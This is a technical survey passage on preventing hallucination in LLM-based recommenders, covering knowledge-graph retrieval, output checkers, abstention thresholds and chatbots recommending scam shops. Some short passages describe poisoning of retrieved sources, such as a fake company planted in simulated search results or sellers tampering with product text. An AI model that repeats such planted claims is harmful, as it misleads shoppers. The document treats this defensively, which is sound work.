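All of these methods need a list of everything the system may recommend. A shop has one, and a hospital can list its drugs with their doses and routes of administration, but no list covers every walk in the Andes or every sensible response to a legal threat.

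If the list is incomplete, a strict constraint stops the model from recommending real options that are missing from it. Suppose the best trail for a traveller is a small local one that the gazetteer leaves out. The software will block its name and recommend a listed trail, which may be less suitable or more dangerous. The developer can add an entry meaning "nothing suitable" to the tree, but the model will rarely choose it without training examples in which that is the right answer. If the list has many gaps, it may be better to let the model write freely and mark any name that isn't on the list as unconfirmed.

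Even when a system can only recommend items from a list, it can still make false claims about those items or about the user. A database of court decisions would not have stopped Westlaw's tool from misstating *Robers*, and a list of drugs can't show that a patient has no allergies.

These methods restrict only the choice of item, so the explanation that accompanies it can still be false. Liao and colleagues show a description that RecLM-cgen generated for a video of Woody Allen's *Take the Money and Run*. The year, director and stars are correct, but nothing in the product's own description supports the claim that the video is available "through various retailers".

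If the model writes the reasons for a recommendation and the software then replaces the item with the nearest real one, the reasons describe a different product. The software should select a real item and look up its record before the model writes about it.

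## Supplying facts from a knowledge graph

A model needs a real item's record to describe it accurately, and a developer can keep these records in a knowledge graph. The facts in the graph also connect items to one another, so software can use them to choose and explain recommendations.

### One request through a small graph

Suppose a film service has a graph of eight triples.

| Entity | Relation | Entity |
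|---|---|---|
| *Interstellar* | directed by | Christopher Nolan |
| *Interstellar* | genre | science fiction |
| *Arrival* | directed by | Denis Villeneuve |
| *Arrival* | genre | science fiction |
| *Dunkirk* | directed by | Christopher Nolan |
| *Dunkirk* | genre | war |
| *Blade Runner 2049* | directed by | Denis Villeneuve |
| *Blade Runner 2049* | genre | science fiction |

A user who has watched *Interstellar* and *Arrival* asks what to watch next.

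1. The software links the two titles in the user's history to entities in the graph.
2. It retrieves the four facts about those films and follows each one a step further. Nolan leads to *Dunkirk*, while Villeneuve and science fiction both lead to *Blade Runner 2049*.
3. It ranks the results. Three paths run from the user's history to *Blade Runner 2049* (one through Villeneuve and two through science fiction), but only one runs to *Dunkirk*.
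4. It adds the highest-ranked facts to the model's input, along with the history and the request.
5. The model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* and explains that it is a science fiction film by the director of *Arrival*.

Counting paths is a crude way to rank. The systems described below compare vectors instead, but their steps come in much the same order.

A developer can trace this explanation to three triples. If the model adds that the user loves Villeneuve's work, no triple supports that claim. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *KG4RecEval* that most existing graphs cover items and their features but not users. A graph can therefore help with false claims about items, but seldom with unsupported claims about the user.

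### Facts in training or facts in the prompt

A developer can give the model these facts during training or at inference, when a user makes a request. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews both approaches for language models in general. During training, the developer can rewrite triples as ordinary sentences and add them to the text the model learns from. The developer can also replace the correct entity in a sentence with a wrong one, so that the model learns to tell true statements from false ones. Another method is to train a vector for each entity and add a module to the model that takes these vectors as input.

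Training the model on the graph makes requests fast, because the system doesn't have to look anything up. It also lets the developer add text about obscure items, which models otherwise have the least information about. But the facts are then fixed until the model is retrained, so they go out of date, and nobody can tell which of them led to a particular recommendation. Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model can also make it more likely to hallucinate.

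Retrieving facts at inference lets the developer correct a fact without retraining the model and record which facts the model received. The main drawback is the time it takes. The same review cites searches that took more than 600 seconds on dense graphs, although caching made one system nearly seven times faster. Building a graph from ordinary text is also slow. One system took 281 minutes to index a million tokens with GPT-4. A shop that already stores its products in a database avoids most of that work.

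Retrieval is the better choice for stock, prices and closures, which can change overnight. Directors and genres hardly ever change, so training a model on them is less risky.

### How K-RagRec works

*Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM-based Recommendation* describes K-RagRec, which combines the two approaches by retrieving facts at inference and passing them to the LLM through a network trained in advance.

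The first stage is indexing. A small language model, SentenceBERT, turns the text of every entity and relation into a vector. A *graph neural network* (GNN) then updates each entity's vector by mixing in information from its neighbours. After one round of updates, the vector for *Arrival* reflects Villeneuve and science fiction, and after two it also reflects *Blade Runner 2049*. K-RagRec stores the vector from every round, so it can search for a film's immediate facts or for a wider set of connected facts. Each stored vector represents a *subgraph*, the part of the graph within a certain number of steps of the entity.

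For each request, K-RagRec looks up only the items in the user's history that fall below a popularity threshold, on the assumption that the LLM already knows the popular ones. Skipping them saves a lot of time. With K-RagRec, a request took 1.06 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds without retrieval and 5.86 seconds for G-Retriever, another system that retrieves subgraphs.

For each item it looks up, K-RagRec compares the item's text with the stored vectors and fetches the three most similar subgraphs. If five films in the history are below the threshold, it fetches 15 subgraphs. It then compares all 15 with a vector for the whole request and keeps the five closest matches. This second comparison favours the facts about the films that are most relevant to the user's history as a whole.

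A second GNN turns each of the five subgraphs into a vector. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the form that the LLM uses for its tokens, and the software places them in front of the prompt. During training, the researchers adjusted the two GNNs and the projector, but not the LLM, to raise the predicted probability of the item that the user chose next.

This design gives up some advantages of retrieval. A developer can record which subgraphs K-RagRec retrieved, but can't read the vectors that the LLM receives. Correcting a fact also takes more work than editing a triple. Each triple affects the vectors of every entity within three or four steps, and the developer has to recompute those vectors before the correction takes full effect.

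### What the K-RagRec experiments measured

The researchers tested K-RagRec on two sets of film ratings from MovieLens and one of book ratings from Amazon, with facts from the public graph Freebase. The model received the last ten items in a user's history and 20 options, made up of the item the user chose next and 19 random others. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows the accuracy with Llama 2 as the language model.

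| Method | Form of the facts | Trained part | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-20M | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Text | Text | None | 7.6% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| KAPING | Text | None | 7.9% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| KG-Text with prompt tuning | Text | Prompt vectors | 7.8% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| GraphToken | Vectors | Graph encoder | 26.8% | 18.6% | 32.6% |
| G-Retriever | Vectors | Graph encoder | 27.4% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
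| K-RagRec | Vectors | GNNs and projector | 43.5% | 60.0% | 50.8% |
| KG-Text with LoRA | Text | LLM, through LoRA | 40.2% | 60.9% | 44.6% |
| K-RagRec with LoRA | Vectors | All of these | 46.6% | 63.7% | 51.6% |

Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 did little better than chance when it received the facts as text. After fine-tuning on the same kind of text, it could do the task, and on MovieLens-20M it slightly outperformed a version of K-RagRec that had not been fine-tuned. Supplying the facts as text therefore works, at least for a model that has learned the task. All the models tested have only seven or eight billion parameters, and current models may not need this training.

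Every method in the table uses the graph, so the table can't show how much the graph itself contributed. The ablations don't show this either, because the researchers removed the indexing network, the popularity rule, the re-ranking and the GNN encoder one at a time, but never the facts. Accuracy fell each time. It fell most when they removed the encoder and supplied the triples as text, by 37% on films and 45.9% on books.

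A trained model with no graph might also have scored well above chance. Films people choose to watch tend to be more popular than films picked at random, so a model could do well by learning to choose the most familiar title.

Two other results suggest that the facts did help. When the right answers were all films that few people had watched, K-RagRec with Qwen2 was still right 40.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% in the ordinary test. G-Retriever fell from 30.4% to 18.5%. Choosing the most familiar title would have failed in this test. When K-RagRec was trained on films and tested on books, it reached 39.0% with Llama 2, without any training on which books people chose. Testing a version trained on a scrambled graph would have given more convincing evidence than either result.

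### The direct test of hallucination

The researchers also planted a few fictional films among the options and counted how often the model recommended one.

| Model | Without K-RagRec | With K-RagRec |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 39.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2 | 4.7% | 0.9% |

These are large reductions, and researchers have rarely tested a graph-based recommender directly for hallucination. But the test compared an untrained model with a trained system. A made-up film was never the right answer in training, because nobody could have watched it, so K-RagRec could have learned to avoid unfamiliar titles without using any facts from the graph. To separate the effect of training from that of the graph, the researchers would have needed a model with the same training but no graph.

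The test also differs from the usual problem of invented items, because the model chose a letter from A to T and so couldn't make up a title. It had to recognise a false item that somebody else had put on the list. A shop faces this problem when a seller lists a fake product, and a chatbot faces it when its search results include a fake shop.

### Letting the language model interpret the graph

K-RagRec uses a graph to fill gaps in the LLM's knowledge. *Comprehending Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (Cui, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoLaKG, which instead uses an LLM to fill gaps in the graph.

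CoLaKG prepares the items in advance by prompting an LLM with facts from the graph. For *Titanic*, the prompt includes triples such as (Titanic, Directed by, James Cameron) and related films such as *Aliens*, which Cameron also directed. Any attribute the graph lacks is marked "missing". A popular entity can have too many connections to list, so the software takes a random sample of the related films. The prompt asks the LLM to fill in the missing attributes, summarise the film and describe the kind of user who would like it. Another model turns the answer into a vector.

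The software then compares the vectors of all items and links each item to those most similar to it. This can connect two films that are separated in the graph. A conventional system might represent "horror" and "thriller" as entities 51 and 320, with nothing in the numbers to indicate that the genres are related. But an LLM's descriptions of a horror film and a thriller will probably have much in common. CoLaKG also has the LLM describe each user from the items in their history. A conventional recommender then combines the item and user vectors with the records of who chose what.

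CoLaKG is fast because it doesn't run the LLM when a user makes a request, and like any LLM-enhanced recommender, it can't invent an item. Its risk comes from asking the LLM to supply missing facts. If the graph doesn't list a new film's director, the LLM may name the wrong one, and CoLaKG will then treat the film as more similar to that director's work. Users wouldn't see this error, just as they wouldn't see the made-up film critics in EchoTrace.

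A developer who uses this method should mark which facts came from the graph and which from the LLM. Facts from the LLM may be good enough for ranking, where an error does little harm, but they shouldn't count as evidence for an explanation.

### Accuracy is a poor substitute for counting errors

Researchers often present knowledge graphs as a remedy for hallucination but report only recommendation accuracy. For example, *KERAG_R* (2025) describes a system that trains a network to pick the most relevant triple for each user. It reports that the system did up to 14.89% better on Amazon books than RecRanker, an earlier LLM-based recommender. This is evidence of better recommendations, but it doesn't show whether the system makes fewer false claims.

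Accuracy and hallucination can rise together. Suppose a recommender names one item for each of 100 users. At first, 40 are right, 55 are real but wrong, and 5 don't exist. After a change, 50 are right, 40 are real but wrong, and 10 don't exist. Accuracy rises by a quarter, but the number of invented items doubles. In a multiple-choice test where every option is a real item, the recommender can't invent items, so higher accuracy can't come from inventing fewer. Accuracy scores also leave out the recommender's explanations.

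Nor does higher accuracy prove that a system is using the facts in its graph. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten graph-based recommenders on four datasets of films, books and music. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first item that the user likes is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. Each liked item in the test competed with 50 random ones. They then calculated how efficiently each system used its graph:

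KGER = (M(G) − M(G − Δ)) / (Δ × M(G))

M(G) is the accuracy with the full graph, and M(G − Δ) is the accuracy after removing or falsifying a share Δ of it. If removing the whole graph lowers accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45, KGER is 0.1. A negative value means the system was more accurate with the damaged graph.

They removed the facts in two ways. One version of the graph recorded only which users had chosen which items. The other linked each item only to itself, so it held no information. The table shows four of the 40 combinations of system and dataset.

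| System and dataset | Real graph | Users' choices only | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKG, Last.FM (music) | 0.558 | 0.790 | 0.538 |
| KGAT, Book-Crossing | 0.349 | 0.418 | 0.320 |
| DiffKG, MovieLens-1M | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| KGRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.363 |

When users' choices replaced the facts, 19 of the 40 combinations did better than with the real graph. This isn't a clean test of removing the facts, because it also gives the system its interaction data a second time in a new form. CFKG and KGAT did better with this version but worse with the empty graph, so their gain must have come from the extra use of the interaction data. With the empty graph, accuracy fell in 28 combinations, rose in ten and stayed the same in two. The facts therefore helped in most cases, but usually very little, with a median loss of about 1% when they were removed. KGRec was the main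 exception, losing 46% of its accuracy on MovieLens-1M and more than a fifth on two other datasets.

False facts in the knowledge graph reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues replaced the entities and relation in randomly chosen triples, so a genre could appear as a film's director. Only one of the ten systems, KGIN, got steadily worse as the share of false triples grew. The others kept between 87% and 102% of their original accuracy. KTUP's accuracy fell by only 0.3% on average when every triple was false.

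One likely reason is that users' histories already contain much of the information in the graph. People who like Villeneuve have often watched several of his films, so a system can recommend another one without knowing who directed it. In line with this, most systems depended least on the graph for MovieLens-1M, the densest dataset. But damaging the graph did not always lower accuracy even for new users, who have short histories.

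All ten systems are conventional recommenders without an LLM, so we can't infer from the study how much a graph helps K-RagRec. The study does show why a test needs a version without the graph. If accuracy barely changes when the facts are false, a developer who watches only accuracy may not notice that the graph has become unreliable. An LLM that writes explanations from the same graph would repeat the false facts to users.

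A better experiment would train the same recommender with the real graph, an empty graph and a scrambled graph, then count both unsupported claims and correct recommendations. If the model relies on the graph, its explanations should get worse with the scrambled graph, even if its recommendations don't.

### How a graph fails

Knowledge graphs cover some subjects much better than others. In the K-RagRec experiments, Freebase contained 99% of the films in MovieLens-1M but only 4.8% of the books in the Amazon dataset. It had about 100 triples for each film it covered and fewer than three for each book. When facts are missing, the model relies on what it learned in training, so errors tend to be more common for obscure items. K-RagRec's popularity rule looks up less popular items, but these are often the ones a graph covers worst.

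A gap in the knowledge graph can also make a real item look invented. The K-RagRec paper gives "Godmother" as an example of a non-existent film that an LLM might recommend to someone who had watched *The Godfather*. But *Godmother* is a real Hindi film, released in 1999. A system that treated every title outside its graph as fictional would reject it if the graph had no entry for it.

Stale facts are hard to notice because they look like current ones. Errors will accumulate in relations that change, such as opening times and availability, while directors and genres remain correct. Google stopped accepting edits to Freebase in 2015, eight years before Llama 2 came out, so in these experiments the graph was older than the model it was supposed to update. Graphs that software builds from documents also go stale, because most systems must rebuild the whole graph to add anything. The review by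 Wang, Hu and colleagues mentions one newer method, EraRAG, that cuts update time by 95%.

An LLM's information can be out of date even for popular items. Its training data may describe a famous waterfall in detail but predate the closure of the trail last month. A system that looks up only obscure items would recommend the waterfall without checking the graph, even if the graph already recorded the closure. For facts that change, the developer should have the system look up every item.

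In the film example, the software might link *Arrival* to *The Arrival*, a 1996 science fiction film. A *wrong entity link* like this supplies facts that are true and consistent with each other but describe another item. The explanation might then include praise for the wrong director. K-RagRec can make this error because it searches by text similarity, so a near-identical title can rank highly. A developer whose catalogue has item numbers can avoid the problem by linking each number to its entity once and checking the release year or manufacturer's code at that point.

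*Irrelevant retrieval* happens because the number of connected entities grows quickly with each step through the graph. If every entity has 20 neighbours, up to 400 entities are two steps away and 8,000 are three steps away. Most have little to do with the request, and a common genre or a large studio can connect thousands of films that share nothing else. In the K-RagRec experiments, fetching one subgraph per item left out useful facts, while fetching more than three brought in irrelevant ones. The usual sign of irrelevant retrieval is an explanation based on trivia, such as two films having the same distributor. The developer can test for it by removing the lowest-ranked facts and repeating the request. If the recommendation changes, those facts were influencing the model more than they should.

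Finally, the model may receive the right facts and ignore them. This is hard to notice when the graph matches what the model learned in training, because the answer is correct either way. To check, the developer can change one triple in a test copy of the graph, so that Greta Gerwig directs *Blade Runner 2049*, and ask the model to explain why it recommends the film. If the model still names the real director, Denis Villeneuve, it is relying on its training and would probably ignore a genuine correction too. If it names Gerwig, it is following the graph even where the graph is wrong, which makes the graph's accuracy more important.

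### When the source itself is bad

A test of shopping advice shows that a model can recommend risky websites when it retrieves from unreliable sources. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. The questions covered online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

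Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). It counted sites as risky if they impersonated a brand or sold suspected counterfeits. It also counted abandoned web addresses, which may be harmless today but which a fraudster could take over later.

The overall rate was about 9%, but this includes answers that warned the user about the site. The chatbot recommended shopping at the site in 57% of the risky answers, gave the link without comment in 34%, and advised against using the site in 9%. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of its risky answers.

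The chatbots did worse on questions about international delivery and regional websites, where 16% of answers included risky sites. Some of these answers used a bad source and also invented facts, naming regional shops for brands that have none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the products sold there were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones, probably because a small brand's real site competes less strongly with fake ones in the search results.

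Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and its broad definition of risk raises the rates. It used prepared questions, so the results don't measure how many shoppers followed a bad link or lost money. The rate also fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, so the figures may already be out of date.

The marketing agency Fractl tested the effect of a bad source more directly by placing a made-up company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of the nine models recommended the fake company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. Newer models may be better at rejecting unverified information they retrieve, but one model is weak evidence for this.

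A graph that a shop's own staff maintain is much harder to contaminate than the web searches these chatbots relied on. But software that builds a graph from web pages can turn a fraudulent claim into a triple such as (this site, official shop of, Stüssy). The triple may be even more misleading than the page, because it leaves out the odd web address and implausible discounts that could have made a reader suspicious. Sellers can also tamper with sources that look internal, such as product descriptions. In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues warn that recommenders that use LLMs are especially vulnerable to small, malicious changes in such text.

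Developers can reduce the risk by storing the source and date of every triple and accepting some relations only from certain sources. For instance, they could accept a link between a brand and its official shop only from the brand's own records. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, since pages that copy the same false claim add no evidence.

It is also important to record closures, as the case of the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley shows. The company went into administration in January 2026, and Next absorbed it. Its official website disappeared, but people kept looking for it. Futurism reports that when someone asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags, it recommended fraudulent copies of the shop. If the old address had only been deleted from a graph, a search engine could still have supplied a fake one. A triple stating that the retailer no longer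 has an official website would have given the model that fact to pass on to the customer.

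## Checking the output before the user sees it

A model given the right facts can still make false claims, and users can't be relied on to notice them. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found that neither people nor LLMs reliably detect false content in explanations of recommendations. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating LLM-based recommenders, also reports a gap between how highly experts rated explanations and how accurate the explanations were. A checker therefore needs evidence to compare the explanation with, because an LLM that receives only the explanation may well approve false claims.

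### From draft to display

Suppose an outdoor shop's recommender drafts this message: "The Ridgeline jacket is waterproof, weighs 300 grams and is ideal for your cycle to work." The system can check it in five steps.

1. **Confirm that the item exists and is available.** This is a plain lookup of the item number in the catalogue and the customer's size in the stock records.
2. **Split the explanation into claims.** This needs a model, which here finds three: the jacket is waterproof, it weighs 300 grams, and the customer cycles to work.
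3. **Fetch evidence for each claim.** The first two claims need the product record and the third needs the customer's history. A lookup is enough if the shop stores these facts in labelled fields, but finding the right passage in a manual or a pile of reviews usually takes a search model.
4. **Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.** The record gives the weight as 340 grams, so simple arithmetic can reject the second claim. The record also describes the fabric as water-resistant, and deciding whether that supports "waterproof" takes a model or a rule written in advance. The customer's history contains one bicycle light, which doesn't show that they cycle to work.
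5. **Show, revise or abstain.** A fixed rule can make this choice, though rewriting the text usually needs a model.

The system could change the message to "The Ridgeline jacket is water-resistant and weighs 340 grams." This is accurate, but if the customer asked for a waterproof jacket, the correction removes the reason for recommending this one, and the system has to choose another. The developer should also check the revised text. The rewriting model can add new errors, and deleting a sentence can remove a warning the customer needed.

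Haque, Mehdi and colleagues built a similar question-answering pipeline in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B first answers from memory, and the system rates the claims in its answer. If the rating reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer at once. Otherwise the system searches trusted sources on the subject, discards irrelevant documents, has the model write a new answer and compares each claim with the documents. If support is too weak, the system searches the open web, and if that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

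On the benchmark where the pipeline did best, another model rated the pipeline's answers above the unaided model's 83.7% of the time. The pipeline failed most persistently on questions with a false assumption, which it tended to answer anyway. A recommender could make the same mistake if a customer asked for the waterproof version of a jacket that comes in only one version, so the developer should check the request as well as the reply.

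### Entailment models

An entailment model can do the judging in step 4. Kabongo and Guigue compared each statement in an explanation with every statement in the evidence and kept the highest score. This makes sense because one good piece of evidence is enough, but every extra statement adds another chance of a false match. If the model wrongly scores 1% of irrelevant statements as support, and these errors are independent, a false claim passes about 5% of the time against five statements and 55% of the time against 80, which is about as many as all the reviews of a typical beauty product contain. Selecting the few relevant statements first is safer.

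Comparing statements in pairs also fails when a claim depends on two facts. Checking "lighter than the jacket you bought last year" requires the weights of both jackets, and a simple calculation would do this better than an entailment model.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small entailment model with a larger LLM. The benchmark asks models to write about 200 words on a subject from a knowledge graph, such as Robin Williams, and to include three particular facts. The software sets aside refusals and answers about the wrong subject. The entailment model then looks for each fact, and the LLM checks only the facts for which the entailment model found no support. If the LLM reports support where the entailment model found a contradiction, a further check decides. The fact check agreed with human judgement 87.74% of the time.

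This order saves money, but a false claim that passes the small model's check never gets a second one. The developer could require claims about allergies to pass both models' checks. The benchmark checks only whether three known facts appear in the answer, so an answer with an invented fourth fact would still pass. A recommender has to find evidence for every claim in the text.

Kabongo and Guigue, like Xie and colleagues, used entailment on explanations of recommendations to compare systems, not to block text before anyone saw it.

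### Detectors that use the graph

Entailment models compare sentences and ignore how facts connect. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains a graph neural network to use those connections. For a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", software retrieves the part of a knowledge graph around Australia, and an LLM picks one or more entities from it as the answer. KG-Guard marks the entities in the question and the ones the LLM picked, and adds a node for the question. A small classifier then uses the network's output to estimate the probability that each picked entity is wrong. The detector needs only the question, the graph and the answer, so it works with models whose internals the developer can't inspect.

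KG-Guard's F1 scores were 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on ComplexWebQuestions and 84.3 on the Polish benchmark PUGG. The last two are close to the 83.5 that a detector would score by flagging every answer, since about 72% of the answers in those benchmarks were wrong. On WebQSP, where about half were wrong, flagging every answer would score 65.9, so KG-Guard's 82.0 is a clear improvement.

F1 also doesn't measure how many correct answers pass the check. The precision, recall and accuracy that Sawczyn and colleagues report imply that KG-Guard wrongly flagged roughly one correct answer in eight on WebQSP, a third on ComplexWebQuestions and three fifths on PUGG. A shop whose recommendations are mostly correct could not accept the PUGG rate. It could raise the threshold for flagging an answer, but the detector would then miss more wrong answers.

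Sending flagged answers back to the LLM for up to five rounds of correction raised the share of WebQSP questions with a completely correct set of answers from 42.8% to 60.4%. Most of the gain came in the first round. This process can't help if the right answer is missing from the retrieved part of the graph.

*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called LUCID that also uses the LLM's attention scores, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. In one example, the LLM had to name a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The graph listed MarketMakers as a business conference, but the LLM chose Dealmakers Expo because the name sounded like one. LUCID combines the attention given to each fact with the fact's similarity to the question, and a graph neural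 network estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. LUCID requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models only over the internet rarely provide.

LUCID classified 66% to 79% of responses correctly, depending on the test set. But only about 30% of the responses contained hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would be correct about 70% of the time. The AUC is more informative than accuracy here. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, which means LUCID usually gave a response with hallucinations a higher score than one without.

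An output check can be good enough to decide which answers need a second attempt. Zhu and colleagues had a small model answer every question and sent only those with suspicious answers to a much larger one. This cost 55.4% less than using the large model for every question, and accuracy was only about 1% lower.

### Models that correct or doubt their own drafts

Retrieval before writing finds facts about the request, but a draft may bring in people or products that the request never mentioned. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, therefore look facts up after the model has written a draft. Their method, KGR, has five steps:

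1. The LLM extracts the factual claims from its draft, such as "Nicolas Chopin was born on June 17, 1771".
2. It identifies the entities in the claims, and the software retrieves their triples from the public graph Wikidata.
3. The LLM selects the relevant triples.
4. It compares them with the claims and suggests corrections. Wikidata gives Chopin's father's date of birth as 15 April.
5. It rewrites the draft, and the process can start again.

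Guan and colleagues report significant improvements on three benchmarks, but they used only 50 questions from each. If a system gets half of 50 questions right, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63%, so a modest improvement could be due to chance. The method also can't check claims that the LLM fails to extract in the first step.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) use a method called VeriFY to train a model to check its own answers without an outside source. Each training example starts with a trivia question and the model's answer. A larger model then writes a second question that tests the same fact in a different way. The smaller model answers it, then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the example ends with the model declining to answer. The researchers exclude false answers from the training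 loss so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them.

Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY cut hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3% for a recall loss of 0.4% to 5.7%. Their detailed trivia results show a larger loss. With the false parts excluded, recall was between 85% and 94%, so the models declined 6% to 15% of the questions they could have answered. The reported recall loss may be the drop in correct answers as a share of all questions. For Gemma-2-9B, one version of the method cut wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%.

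The method is weaker on facts that change. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes current events, about 42% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were still wrong after training, even though it could abstain. A recommender trained this way could consistently recommend a jacket that the shop stopped selling last week.

The tests of KG-Guard, LUCID, KGR and VeriFY all used factual questions, not recommendations. This matters especially for KG-Guard, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong. Dozens of jackets may suit the same customer, so there is no single right recommendation, and a developer would have to label individual claims instead. Sawczyn and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each combination of LLM and retrieval method, so a shop might need to retrain its own whenever it changed models.

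Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on recommendation in *Verifiable Reasoning for LLM-based Generative Recommendation*. Their system, VRec, checks the model's reasoning about a user's preferences at intermediate steps, before the model names an item. VRec improved recommendations on four datasets, but this doesn't show that it made fewer false claims.

### What the checker blocks and what it misses

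Suppose a recommender makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the sound ones, so it blocks 40 false recommendations and 95 sound ones. Users see the remaining 865, of which 10 are false. The error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but about 70% of the blocked recommendations are sound.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is false, F the cost of showing a false one, and B the cost of blocking a sound one. Showing the recommendation costs pF on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

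p > B / (B + F)

If showing a false recommendation is three times as harmful as blocking a sound one, the checker should block anything with more than a 25% chance of being false. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%.

The table applies this to the same 1,000 recommendations. Blocking a sound recommendation carries a penalty of 1, and the last three columns give the total penalty for different values of F. The catch rates for the lenient and strict settings are made up.

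| Setting | False ones shown | Sound ones blocked | F = 3 | F = 20 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Lenient: catches 50%, wrongly blocks 2% | 25 | 19 | **94** | 519 | 2,519 |
| Medium: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 10% | 10 | 95 | 125 | **295** | 1,095 |
| Strict: catches 96%, wrongly blocks 40% | 2 | 380 | 386 | 420 | **580** |

The lenient setting might suit a bookshop and the strict one a pharmacy. Zhu and colleagues chose LUCID's threshold to maximise the geometric mean of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound responses passed, which ignores how much harm a hallucination could do. The medium setting scores higher on this measure than the strict one (0.85 against 0.76), so the same rule would favour it even for a pharmacy.

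The formula also assumes that the checker's probabilities are accurate. KG-Guard's were off by 2 to 8 percentage points on average, which is good for a detector but larger than a 1% threshold. When the stakes are high, it is safer to run the checker on outputs that people have labelled and choose the threshold based on the errors it makes.

The right setting also changes when the recommender improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations are false, the medium setting blocks 4 of them along with about 100 correct ones. If a developer upgrades the model without adjusting the checker, the checker may then do more harm than good.

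A checker is more likely to wrongly block an explanation that contains several claims. If it wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of rejecting at least one claim in an explanation with five true claims. Cutting the rejected claim is therefore usually better than blocking the whole recommendation.

### Choosing how to abstain

The simplest way to decide when to abstain is to ask the model how confident it is. Ravikumar tested this on films, toys and local businesses. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Dropping the least confident recommendations reduced the rate of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of 48 tests it increased the rate.

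Ravikumar argues that the models were rating how good each recommendation was, not whether the item existed. Rewording the prompt to refer to the catalogue cut Llama's rate of invented businesses from 12.9% to 1.5%, but also changed which businesses it named. The same prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less confident even though more of its recommendations were real. For a shop, a catalogue lookup is a much better test of whether an item exists. These results also weaken the case for the shortcut in Haque and colleagues' pipeline, which skips the search when the model's own answer gets a high enough rating.

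A system can abstain without refusing the whole request. It can cut a claim, show seven items instead of ten, ask the customer a question or fill the gap with a conventional recommender's choice. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the system should remove or correct it. If there is no evidence, a travel assistant can mark a trail as unconfirmed, but a medical system should leave out an unconfirmed dose.

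Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, add the option of asking an expert. Their system sorts claims into *grounded*, *refuted* and *boundary*, the last for claims that trusted sources neither support nor contradict. It sends a boundary claim to an expert when

priority × (1 − confidence) > cost of review

With a priority of 0.8, a confidence of 0.4 and a cost of 0.3, the left side is 0.48, so the claim goes to the expert. With a confidence of 0.9, the left side is 0.08, and the system decides alone. Claims that the expert confirms become evidence for later checks. This avoids repeated reviews, but one expert's mistake can lead the system to approve many later claims.

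### Shared blind spots and bad evidence

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false recommendations. If their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but if the second is a copy of the first, 20% do. Asking the same model several times has this weakness because the model can repeat a false answer. Yi and colleagues call these repeated false answers shared hallucinations. In the KG-Guard experiments, a method that compared ten answers from the same model had an F1 of 61.2 on WebQSP, lower than the F1 from flagging everything.

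It is harder to tell whether a model is especially bad at judging its own work. Llama-4-Scout had an F1 of 36.7 when judging its own WebQSP answers and 73.4 when judging answers from another system, G-Retriever. But GPT-5-mini, which had written neither set, also had a higher F1 on G-Retriever's answers (85.9) than on Llama-4-Scout's (55.9), so G-Retriever's mistakes were probably just easier to spot. A different model is still the safer choice of checker, though models trained on much the same web pages may share outdated facts.

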